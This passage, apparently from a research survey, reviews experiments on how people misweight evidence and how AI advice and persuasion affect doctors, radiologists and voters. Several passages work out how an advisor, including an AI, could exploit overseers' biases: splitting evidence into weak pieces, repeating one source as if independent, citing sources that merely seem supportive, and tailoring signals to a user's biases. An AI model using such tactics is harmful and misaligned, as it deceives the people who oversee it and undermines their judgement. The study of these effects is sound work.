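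Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people know which way a signal points but only roughly how strong it is. A sensible person who distrusts her own estimate of a signal's strength adjusts it towards the strength she usually meets, which makes weak evidence look stronger and strong evidence look weaker. In their model, the exponent is the variance of the strengths she expects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her own misperception. An exponent of 0.76 means that the second variance is about a third of the first. The model implies that someone accustomed to strong evidence overreads weak evidence more, and doubling the strength she expects raises the weight she gives every signal by about 18 percent. The model takes these expectations as given. If people form them from experience, an advisor could report strong evidence for a while and then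 benefit when people overread its weak evidence.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measure this kind of self-doubt, which they call cognitive uncertainty, by asking people how unsure they are of their answers. Augenblick and colleagues (2024) adapted this question for a follow-up experiment and found that participants who were less sure of their answers overreacted more to weak cards and underreacted more to strong ones. People with low scores on a short reasoning test did the same, and practice at the task reduced both errors. An advisor that converses with its users is well placed to notice which of them sound unsure.

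### A judge whose bias changes direction

Suppose the judge has a prior of 0.25, perceives evidence according to the formula and otherwise updates correctly. To move her to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a report that she perceives as favouring guilt by 3 to 1. Because she underweights evidence that strong, the report has to favour guilt by 3.8 to 1, and she convicts 45 percent of defendants, fewer than a Bayesian would. If her prior were 0.40, she would only need to perceive the report as favouring guilt by 1.5 to 1. She overweights evidence that weak, so she would convict 82 percent, compared with 80 percent for a Bayesian. She is therefore harder to persuade than a Bayesian when her prior is far below 0.5 and easier when it is close.

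A sender can exploit the change of direction by breaking strong evidence into weak pieces. For example, a prosecutor could run the same kind of test repeatedly, show the judge each result as it arrives, and stop when she is ready to convict. The tests are independent and equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants. The figures below are for a judge who applies the formula to each result separately and a prosecutor who can keep testing for as long as he likes.

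| Accuracy of each test | Lead of incriminating results needed to convict | Results needed for a guilty defendant, on average | Share she convicts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 63% | 2 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 54% | 5 | 62 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 51.6% | 10 | 309 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 50.5% | 25 | 2,580 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

From the second row down, the judge convicts more often than the maximum for a Bayesian judge. Splitting the evidence helps the prosecutor here because the judge's bias grows as the pieces get smaller. It would gain the prosecutor nothing if β were constant.

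This strategy has two limits. In another part of the experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed participants three cards at once and found that they underreacted to the number of cards. A judge who lumps many small findings together may therefore give too little weight to how many there are, though the result doesn't settle how people treat a long series. The second limit is patience, since nobody reads 2,580 test results about one defendant. Sixty small observations spread over a week of conversation are more plausible, and by the formula they would be enough to take her past the cap.

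People may even seek out weak evidence. When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Some cards were so uninformative that the best choice was to buy none of them.

The calculation also assumes that the judge uses the base rate correctly. In the follow-up experiment, where the prior was 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, Augenblick and colleagues found modest base-rate neglect alongside the main effect. A small amount of neglect would reverse the first result. If the judge's α is below 0.86, she convicts more than half of defendants on a single strong report, even though she underinfers from it.

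### More possibilities, and a different question

The courtroom example has two states, as do most of the experiments. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of states, represented by bags, from two to eleven. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted at every signal strength tested. The share who overreacted and the size of the overreaction both kept growing as the number of bags rose to eleven.

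Their explanation is that people can't attend to many possibilities at once, so they concentrate on the one that the evidence brings to mind. Suppose an asset is one of five equally likely types, whose chances of a price rise are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. After a price rise, the probability of the best type should go from 20 to 28 percent. A person who thinks mainly of the best type, because it is most likely to produce a rise, will estimate more than 28 percent. The same imprecision that Augenblick and colleagues describe works against this by making people respond too little to the evidence. This second effect is stronger when there are only two types.

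An overseer choosing among several diagnoses or several causes of a fault may therefore overreact to evidence, whereas a judge would underreact. This makes the doctor with β = 2, who prescribed more often when the advisor gave specific reasons, more plausible than the older experiments suggested. But the result comes from settings where the possibilities are ordered from worse to better, as the assets are. Three unrelated diseases have no such order, and Ba and colleagues' model predicts underreaction in some unordered settings.

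They also found that people underreact to evidence for what they already think likely and overreact to surprising evidence, even when there are only two bags. Base-rate neglect would produce the same pattern. The pattern helps the prosecutor, because a judge who starts with a 0.25 probability of guilt would be surprised by an incriminating report and overreact to it.

How people revise their beliefs depends on the question they are asked as well as on the evidence. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants two tasks in the same information environment. People underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast the next outcome. An overseer might then respond too little to a good test result when asked whether a system is sound, and too much to the same result when asked whether its next run will succeed.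 No single β could predict both answers, and an advisor often has some influence over which question the overseer considers.

### Leaving the urn

One objection to experiments that use decks of cards with printed contents is that they resemble a mathematics exam and pay little. In the first card experiment, five of the 500 participants received a bonus, of either $100 or $10. Augenblick and colleagues tried to address this objection in three more natural settings.

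In one setting, 500 basketball fans estimated the probability that a team would win as a game unfolded. A basket that puts a team ahead changes its chance of winning only a little in the first quarter but a great deal in the last. Compared with a statistical forecast, the fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late in it. The other two settings were betting markets, with about 260,000 sporting events, and options on the S&P 500 index over about 20 years.

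Nobody knows the correct probabilities in a market, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property that Bayesian beliefs must have. On average, the squared change in belief equals the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief π is π × (1 − π). The prosecutor's best investigation moves a Bayesian judge from 0.25 to 0 or 0.5, so the squared change is always 0.0625. The judge's uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to an average of 0.125, also a drop of 0.0625. The judge with β = 2 makes moves of the same size but ends at 0.5 in 68 percent of cases, so her uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.017. An auditor could detect that gap from her stated beliefs without knowing who was guilty or how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

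Market beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and news carried little information. Near the end they moved too little or about the right amount, and in the options market this shift came roughly two weeks before the contracts expired. Prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so they measure beliefs less cleanly than the card experiments do. But the market evidence involves professionals and large sums, and it shows the same pattern as the experiments.

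People do not always underreact to strong evidence in the laboratory. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compared an urn task with versions told as a story, and participants overreacted in all of them. The estimated strength of reaction, which would be 1 for a Bayesian, was 2.1 with the urn and 3.3 with a story in one group, and about 2.1 with both in another. The judge with β = 2 is thus within the range measured in experiments, though she is far from typical of the older ones.

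### Counting one source several times

The evidence on correlation neglect comes mainly from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased estimate. One group of participants saw all four numbers. The other saw A's number and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could calculate the other three numbers from these, so both groups had the same information.

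In one task the true number was 10 and four computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The best estimate for both groups is the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. Someone who averages the second set without accounting for the repeated use of the 12 gets 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

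The two groups differed significantly, in the predicted direction, in nine of ten tasks. Those who saw averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of typical earnings excluding the show-up fee. They knew who reported what, because the instructions included a diagram of it and participants could not begin until they had correctly answered questions about the diagram, including calculating the averages from sample numbers.

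Someone who neglects the overlap gives A 62.5 percent of the weight in her estimate, when the correct weight is 25 percent. Adding intermediaries doesn't reduce A's weight much. With ten of them, each averaging A with an independent source, she would still give A 55 percent of the weight instead of the correct 9 percent. A sender who controlled A would therefore control more than half of the weight in her estimate.

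Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. Most people were near one end or the other, and the median in the main version was 0.68. When payments were tripled, participants spent longer on the tasks but did no better, with a median of 0.65. Two other versions with the same basic structure had lower medians, 0.24 and 0.39. When most people are near one of two extremes, a modest shift in how many are at each can change the median a lot.

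Other versions showed what made the mistake more or less common:

- With only two computers and one intermediary it essentially disappeared, though here the intermediary's average was itself the correct answer.
- With the same two computers and three intermediaries it came back, although the arithmetic was no harder.
- When participants faced both kinds of information in alternation, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they had, most gave correct answers. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do worked about as well.
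- Trading on the estimates in a market, with the true value and everyone's profits revealed after each round, taught them little or nothing.

Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can correct for reports that share a source but fail to notice when they need to. Software that marks which reports share a source may therefore help an overseer. A general lesson in statistics would not, and Enke and Zimmermann expect that a reminder in one setting would not carry over to another. An overseer reading five AI-written summaries also has no diagram showing where each came from, so she would need one before the prompts that worked in the Bonn experiments could help.

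Naive judges are partly protected when a prosecutor can't tell them apart from judges who account for correlation. Suppose half of all judges neglect correlation completely and the rest not at all. If the prosecutor presents ten copies of a weak report to all of them, they convict 46 percent of defendants on average, fewer than under the standard investigation. If the prosecutor can tell the two types apart, the conviction rate rises to 71 percent.

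The theorem of full manipulation requires that copies of a message make people more certain, which Enke and Zimmermann's experiment doesn't establish. They asked for a best estimate, and their naive participants averaged the messages. The average of ten identical messages is the same as one of them, so a prosecutor would gain nothing by sending copies to a judge who averaged. The judge who convicts on ten copies multiplies the evidence instead. The size of the danger depends more on which rule people follow when judging guilt or innocence than on how many of them neglect correlation. The underreaction to the number of cards suggests that few people multiply in full.

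### Learning from other people

Experiments on social learning have to separate people who copy colleagues out of naivety from people who have good reason to follow them. An invented example shows how the two differ. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. Anna has a report that favours guilt by 3 to 1 and says so. Ben and Cara hear only her, and each has independent evidence that favours innocence by 1.5 to 1, so each announces odds of 2 to 1 for guilt. Dora has no evidence and hears all three.

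If she is naive, she multiplies 3 by 2 by 2 and becomes 92 percent sure of guilt. If she is Bayesian, she realises that Ben and Cara would have agreed with Anna had they found nothing, so their milder opinions mean that they found evidence of innocence. The correct odds are 3 / 1.5², which puts her belief at 57 percent, down from 75 percent after hearing Anna alone. Hearing two more colleagues who lean towards guilt should therefore make her less sure of it, an effect Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin call anti-imitation. Tests built around this effect are informative because naive and Bayesian learners change their beliefs in opposite directions.

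With real colleagues, Dora also has to guess how well Ben and Cara reason. If she thinks they ignored Anna, she is right to take their opinions at face value. Enke and Zimmermann used computers as intermediaries so that participants didn't have to guess, and participants still neglected the correlation, so doubts about other people's reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Experiments with live groups give mixed evidence of correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann count four studies whose results fit it, including one by Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri that compared naive averaging with Bayesian learning in networks. They list three others that fit it less well, including the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues on influential listeners. Participants in such groups must keep track of several rounds of communication and judge information of uncertain origin,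 so when they make mistakes, it is hard to tell whether they counted something twice, misjudged one another or lost track of the discussion.

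## Laboratory games between senders and receivers

Chance produced the evidence in the card and urn experiments, so participants had no reason to distrust it. In the games below, a sender, either another participant or a program, designs the evidence to get the receiver to take a particular action. If the receiver doesn't take it, either the sender chose a poor design or the receiver resisted a good one.

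### A persuasion game with adjustable commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, built a game that closely follows the example of the prosecutor and the judge. One ball is drawn at random from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender announces a plan, using sliders to set how often he will send each message for each colour. His best plan is to send the message "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, which leaves a Bayesian receiver who gets that message indifferent between the two guesses.

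The sender's commitment varied between groups, with the message coming from the announced plan 20, 80 or 100 percent of the time. Otherwise it came from a second plan, which the sender chose after seeing the ball and which the receiver never saw. In half of the groups the sender could lie, and in the rest he could only tell the truth or send a neutral message. The 384 New York University students who took part kept one role for 25 rounds. In each round they met a new, randomly chosen partner and learned the result. The figures here cover the last ten rounds and come from their working paper of the same title, first issued in 2019.

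Theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. A sender who can lie, like the prosecutor, conveys some information if he can commit, but none otherwise. A sender who can't lie has to reveal every red ball if he can't commit, because the receiver takes a neutral message as a sign of a blue ball. Commitment lets him hide information by promising to send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. With full commitment, either sender should win two thirds of the time.

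The table measures informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an imaginary Bayesian who knows the sender's strategy. The correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the colour and 1 if they reveal it fully.

| How often the announced plan applies | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed | Lying impossible: predicted | Lying impossible: observed |
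|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed informativeness in the predicted direction under both rules, but by less than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to "commitment blindness", in which a sender behaves as if no plan could bind him. When lying was possible and the plan applied 80 percent of the time, 46 percent of strategies were close to the theory. Another 30 percent reported red whatever the ball's color, in both the announced and the secret plan. A Bayesian receiver ignores such reports, so the sender gains nothing from commitment. When lying was impossible, the same blindness led senders to reveal nearly everything.

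Receivers also lost information. With full commitment and lying allowed, the senders' plans lowered the correlation from the predicted 0.50 to 0.34, and the receivers' actual guesses lowered it further, to 0.22. Senders therefore caused more of the shortfall than receivers did in this game.

Receivers understood what commitment meant. When the announced plan always applied, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the plan made red the more likely colour than if it didn't. When the plan applied only 20 percent of the time, the difference was 6 points. Receivers knew exactly how often the plan applied, whereas an overseer reading a developer's published policy doesn't know how often the developer follows it.

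### How much evidence receivers demand

In Nguyen's (2017) *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, the sender gets two red cards and three blue ones and puts each in a red or blue envelope. The receiver sees how the sender filled the envelopes. A computer then picks an envelope at random, and the receiver guesses the colour of the card inside. The sender wins if the guess is red.

Suppose the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes. A red envelope then comes up four times in five, and the card inside is equally likely to be red or blue. If receivers always guessed red when they saw a red envelope, he would win 80 percent of the time. But Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, reports that they did so only about 60 percent of the time, so this plan wins about 48 percent of the time. If he puts only one blue card in with the red ones, a red envelope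 comes up three times in five and holds a red card two times in three. That plan wins up to 60 percent of the time, so he does better by giving up some chances to mislead the receiver.

In 91 percent of rounds, Nguyen's receivers made the guess that theory predicts. The New York receivers followed the evidence much less closely. In a version with 70 participants, full commitment and only two messages, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when red was at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the time when it was less likely. Some guessed blue even when red was nearly certain. The arithmetic may explain part of the difference, because Nguyen's receivers could count cards in envelopes, while the New York receivers had to combine percentages with a prior.

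Nearly nine in ten receivers made more than 80 percent of their guesses as if they followed a fixed personal threshold, guessing red whenever the correct probability of red exceeded it. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian's choices would have produced. The rest demanded either too much evidence or too little. For a sender who can't tell receivers apart, compliance therefore rises gradually with the probability of red instead of jumping suddenly as it does in the theory.

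The label on a message also mattered. When the evidence favoured red or was even, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time after a message called "red" and 38 percent after one called "blue". When the evidence favoured blue, the figures were 21 and 5 percent. A receiver who reacts to the name of a report as well as its content has no distortion function in de Clippel and Zhang's sense. An advisor can also gain a little with such a receiver by calling a weak proposal "safe", without offering better evidence.

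The published supplement describes a version in which the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. She should guess red only if she thinks it at least 75 percent likely, so the sender should report red for only one blue ball in six. About 40 percent of senders' strategies were close to this plan. Another 26 percent would have been about right for the ordinary game but were too uninformative to persuade a Bayesian here. Raising the cost of a wrong red guess led senders to reveal more, though many adjusted too little.

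### Signals designed for the receivers people are

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, replaced the Bayesian receiver with a model fitted to people's choices. In this model, the receiver's belief lies between the correct posterior and some reference belief, as in conservative updating. She then chooses with random error, following the formula used for the quantal response judge. The model also assumes that some share of participants guess at random.

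To test the model, Tang and Ho had 400 online workers guess which of two urns a computer had picked after seeing one ball drawn from it. The workers earned three cents for each correct guess. Half of them knew that the favoured urn had a prior probability of 0.2, and the other half knew that it had 0.4. Each group saw eight urn compositions, for which the correct posterior after a red ball ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. At the same correct posterior, workers in the two groups behaved differently, whereas Bayesians would have behaved alike. The share choosing the favoured urn also rose gradually with the posterior, without a jump at 0.5. On choices not used for fitting, the squared error of Tang and Ho's model was 59 percent lower than the Bayesian model's in one group and 66 percent lower in the other, although the Bayesian model also allowed for random guessers.

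Tang and Ho then calculated how often a sender who wanted receivers to choose the favoured urn would have succeeded with each of the eight compositions. In the group with a prior of 0.4, this sender would have done best with a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. Fréchette and colleagues similarly estimated the sender's best plan against their receivers, and that plan's informativeness can be converted into a posterior.

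| Experiment | Prior | Posterior at which a Bayesian complies | Posterior at which the sender does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fréchette and colleagues, lying allowed | 0.33 | 0.50 | About 0.57 |
| Fréchette and colleagues, lying impossible | 0.33 | 0.50 | About 0.71 |
| Tang and Ho | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Nguyen's design offered the sender nothing between 0.50 and 0.67, so the true optimum there could be lower.

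Tang and Ho compared signals chosen in advance and did not test the fitted model's best signal on new people. Their experiment therefore shows that the Bayesian design is not the best one, but it does not measure how much a fitted design would gain. The running example gives some idea of that gain. Tailoring the investigation to the quantal response judge with λ = 5 raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 25 to 32 percent. The judge's accuracy also rises, from 75 to 86 percent, because the people the prosecutor incriminates are then 68 percent likely to be guilty instead of 50. A sender who learns that his receivers are erratic may thus serve them better, even when he only wants convictions.

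Later, in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (2023), Yu, Tang and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network trained on people's choices. They used the network to design signals, which they report were more effective with human participants. A developer could use a method like this to design signals from a record of its users' choices, without a theory of their biases.

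### Receivers who resent bad advice

A receiver who dislikes how the sender treated her may refuse a recommendation that she knows is probably right. Lu notes that some of Nguyen's receivers may have been punishing senders who chose less informative plans. Au and Li (2018) built such reciprocity into the persuasion model and tested it. Their senders chose posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to do any updating. According to Fréchette and colleagues' summary, behaviour still departed from the standard theory, so mistakes with Bayes' rule can't explain every departure.

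In *Lost in Persuasion*, Eliaz and Eilat work out how a sender should respond to this. In one of their models, the receiver is more likely to disregard a signal the less accurate it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability that the judge throws out the whole investigation and acquits is three times the share of innocent people it incriminates. The prosecutor then does best to incriminate only the guilty. If the probability is only twice that share, he does best to incriminate one innocent person in twelve. With a judge who feels no resentment, he would incriminate one in three.

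Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, found signs of resentment in a game with two receivers. Each receiver decides whether to invest. Investing pays on average only if the state is good, and each receiver's payoff also depends on the other's choice. A program recommended investing or not, either publicly to both receivers or privately to each. In theory, public messages work best when the receivers gain by acting alike, and private ones when they gain by acting differently. In the experiment, public messages did better than predicted in the first setting and as well as private ones in the second.

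Ziegler gives two reasons. First, people responded less predictably to private messages, which require them to guess what the other person heard. Second, receivers invested less after the program privately gave them bad advice while steering the other receiver away from it, but not after they got the same bad advice publicly. The prosecutor who convicts 70 percent of defendants by sending nine judges different reports would probably do worse with real judges, at least if they compared reports. But people who consult a chatbot separately seldom learn what it told anyone else.

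Ziegler also varied how strongly the recommendations favored the program's interests. Receivers followed 78 to 90 percent of recommendations when doing so was in their own interest. They still followed 66 percent when the recommendations favored the program so strongly that theory no longer predicted full compliance. Real receivers thus respond to overreach much less sharply than the Bayesian judge, who stops convicting altogether, so an advisor can experiment more safely.

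### When the receiver can't see the plan

In all these persuasion games, the receiver sees how the sender designed the evidence. An overseer rarely sees this, so experiments that hide the sender's strategy resemble the overseer's position more closely.

Fréchette and colleagues summarise a large literature of that kind. In cheap-talk games, receivers are more trusting and senders more informative than theory predicts. When senders can hide facts but not falsify them, receivers aren't suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2020) found that senders withhold more as a result. A judge with this weakness who heard nothing about a forensic test would fail to conclude that its result favoured the other side.

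Receivers tend to demand more evidence than a Bayesian would when the sender's bias is visible in the design, and to give up too much when they have to infer that bias. Their trust in cheap-talk games does them limited harm in the laboratory, because human senders are more truthful than self-interest would make them. Receivers would place the same trust in an advisor without that reluctance to lie, and it could harm them more.

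Receivers also concede too much to senders in experiments on stories. In *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2023), some participants advised others on a company whose track record both could see, much as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example of the promoter. Investors moved their forecasts towards the advisors' explanations of the record. Explanations that fitted the record better were more persuasive, and advisors with a stake in the forecast shaped their stories to fit it. Barron and Fries tried several safeguards, but investors were surprisingly hard to protect. In *Causal Narratives* (2022), Kendall and Charles gave participants causal accounts of data, including false ones, and these shifted decisions in the direction that theory predicts. If people are persuaded by fit, a truthful rival may do little to protect them, as in the startup example.

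### Unskilled senders

The senders in these games were mostly students who had never designed a signal before. In Nguyen's pilot sessions, their choices looked random. She then cut the options to four, showed senders the average payoff of each and ran 80 rounds. The share choosing the best plan rose from about a third to between 60 and 70 percent. By Lu's count, half of the senders settled on the best plan, a quarter on another one and a quarter on none. Like the commitment-blind senders who reported red whatever the ball's color, Ziegler's human senders if anything pushed too hard. They understood that this would reduce compliance but underestimated by how much.

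A developer can try far more designs than a student can in 80 rounds, so a skilled sender would achieve more than these results show. In the simplest game, however, skill helps only to a limited extent. Against the New York receivers, the best plan with lying allowed sends "red" in about 58 percent of rounds. If 62 percent of receivers comply, as they did on average when the evidence was sufficient, the sender wins at most about 38 percent of the time, compared with up to 33 percent under full honesty and a cap of 67 percent with Bayesian receivers. Skill should matter more when the receiver can't see the plan, because she has no accurate account of the evidence to check the sender's claims against.

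## Trials of people advised by AI

Randomised trials show how people respond to information from an AI instead of a student sender. In some trials the AI predicts as well as it can, and in others the experimenters assign it a position to argue for, which makes it a sender.

### Radiologists and a second reading of the same X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared professionals' use of AI advice with what a Bayesian would have done. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives the probability of each of several conditions. The experimenters varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the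 AI never used. Some radiologists read the same patients both with and without the AI. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five senior chest specialists.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history cut their error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero and hurt when they gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. If the radiologists had been Bayesians with correct beliefs, the extra information could not have systematically reduced their accuracy in these cases.

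To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues adapted Grether's rule:

ln(reported odds) = b × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × ln(odds from her own reading).

A Bayesian has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio conditional on her own reading. The best-fitting version of the model has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In this version she also treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both come from the same image, and so double-counts the information they share.

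The second error can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, the radiologist puts this patient's probability at 60 percent, and the AI puts it at 30. Compared with the 10 percent base rate, 30 percent is evidence for the condition, by nearly 4 to 1, and with the estimated weights she raises her estimate to 67 percent. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same image that worried her, so it should probably have lowered hers. The radiologists' reported probabilities did rise, on average, when the AI gave probabilities between 20 and 60 percent, while the Bayesian model predicted a fall.

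The low weight makes persuasion harder for a self-interested sender, but the sender can exploit the double counting. If the judge in the running example had these weights and treated her 25 percent prior as her own reading, the prosecutor could incriminate only 2.4 percent of innocent defendants, and she would convict 27 percent of all defendants instead of 50. If she also took several reports from one test for independent ones, four copies would raise the conviction rate to 55 percent and ten copies to 77. The figures for copies are an extrapolation, because the radiologists neglected the overlap between the AI's reading and their own but were never shown several AI reports. Even without copies, the sender can gain by telling the judge what she already knows. If she has correctly reached a 40 percent probability of guilt from evidence that favours guilt by 2 to 1, a report that restates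 that evidence raises her estimate to 46 percent.

These weights are averages. Radiologists differed a good deal, and 48 percent of them did better with the AI than without it. Ignorance of the tool doesn't explain the errors, because everyone saw fifty examples of its output and had to answer questions about it before starting, and only 16 percent thought it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients would be best served by the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

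### Doctors and wrong advice

Many trials have since used language models instead of image classifiers. In those that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors again failed to get the full benefit of the AI. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

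Only one trial in that summary tested systematically biased advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a biased AI, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. Unlike the judge in the running example, the clinicians had to guess how much to trust the advice.

Evidence that looks independent can make wrong advice much harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first unaided and then with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

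| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopt correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resist incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Without a supporting source, physicians were about four times as likely to accept correct advice as incorrect advice. With one, they accepted 77 percent of the correct advice and 65 percent of the incorrect advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. Trusting a citation may still be sensible on average if correct answers have supporting sources more often. An advisor whose goal was approval, whether or not its advice was correct, would look for a source that seemed to support each answer.

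Harm of this kind is rare when the AI is usually right and has no aim of its own. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 0.6 percent of observations, including 0.2 percent in which they adopted the AI's error. These low rates reflect well on the tool, but they are weak evidence that pathologists can resist wrong advice, because they received so little of it.

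### Recommendations without a probability

CheXpert gave radiologists a number, but many systems give only a verdict, such as "high risk", and the user doesn't know how often it is wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied such verdicts in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and then gave a second probability. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

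On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved most when it contradicted a belief they had held with near certainty, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. Grether's rule instead predicts small changes near certainty and larger ones at intermediate beliefs. The results fitted better with a rule in which people find the belief closest to their own that is consistent with the recommendation and then move part of the way there.

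Suppose that "Over 21" requires a belief of at least 62 percent, about where people in the experiment stopped reacting, and that she moves a fifth of the way. Compare her with a Bayesian who knows that the recommendation favours "over 21" by 3 to 1.

| Belief before "Over 21" | Bayesian's belief after | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 50% | 75% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% |

The participant overreacts to the AI's advice only when she was most sure that the person was too young, and underreacts otherwise. An overseer like this would be hard to sway when she was undecided, but an advisor could shake her well-founded beliefs by contradicting them without giving reasons.

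About half of the participants learned how often the AI made each recommendation for each age group, which is what a Bayesian needs to know. The same three patterns appeared among them. For the other half, there was no single correct Bayesian answer, because the right change in belief depends on what a person assumes about the AI. Kovach and colleagues therefore compared how well different updating rules fitted the data, rather than measuring how far people strayed from a correct belief.

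### What makes an AI persuasive

A second group of trials gives the AI a position to argue for and measures how far people move towards it. Early trials used single written messages. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports shifts of about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, roughly the same as messages written by ordinary people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

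In the experiments, training a model for persuasion after its basic training raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and a better prompt raised it by up to 27 percent. Telling the model about the person it was talking to or making the model larger mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting more information into the conversation, but they also made that information less accurate. According to The Decoder, 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its prompt told it to pack in information, compared with 78 percent with other prompts.

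These results bear on the theory of stories, in which a private persuader gains by fitting his account to each listener. In the trial, personalisation meant adapting political arguments to the information the AI had about a person. It did not include learning how that person updates beliefs, which is the knowledge that raised the prosecutor's conviction rate in the theoretical models. The small effect is therefore good evidence about tailoring arguments to personal information, but weak evidence about tailoring them to a person's bias.

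*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could, which had been an open question. British participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much ratings changed relative to those of people who had a neutral chat.

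| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
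| AI held to human length and speed | | About 10 |
| AI | | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. None of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

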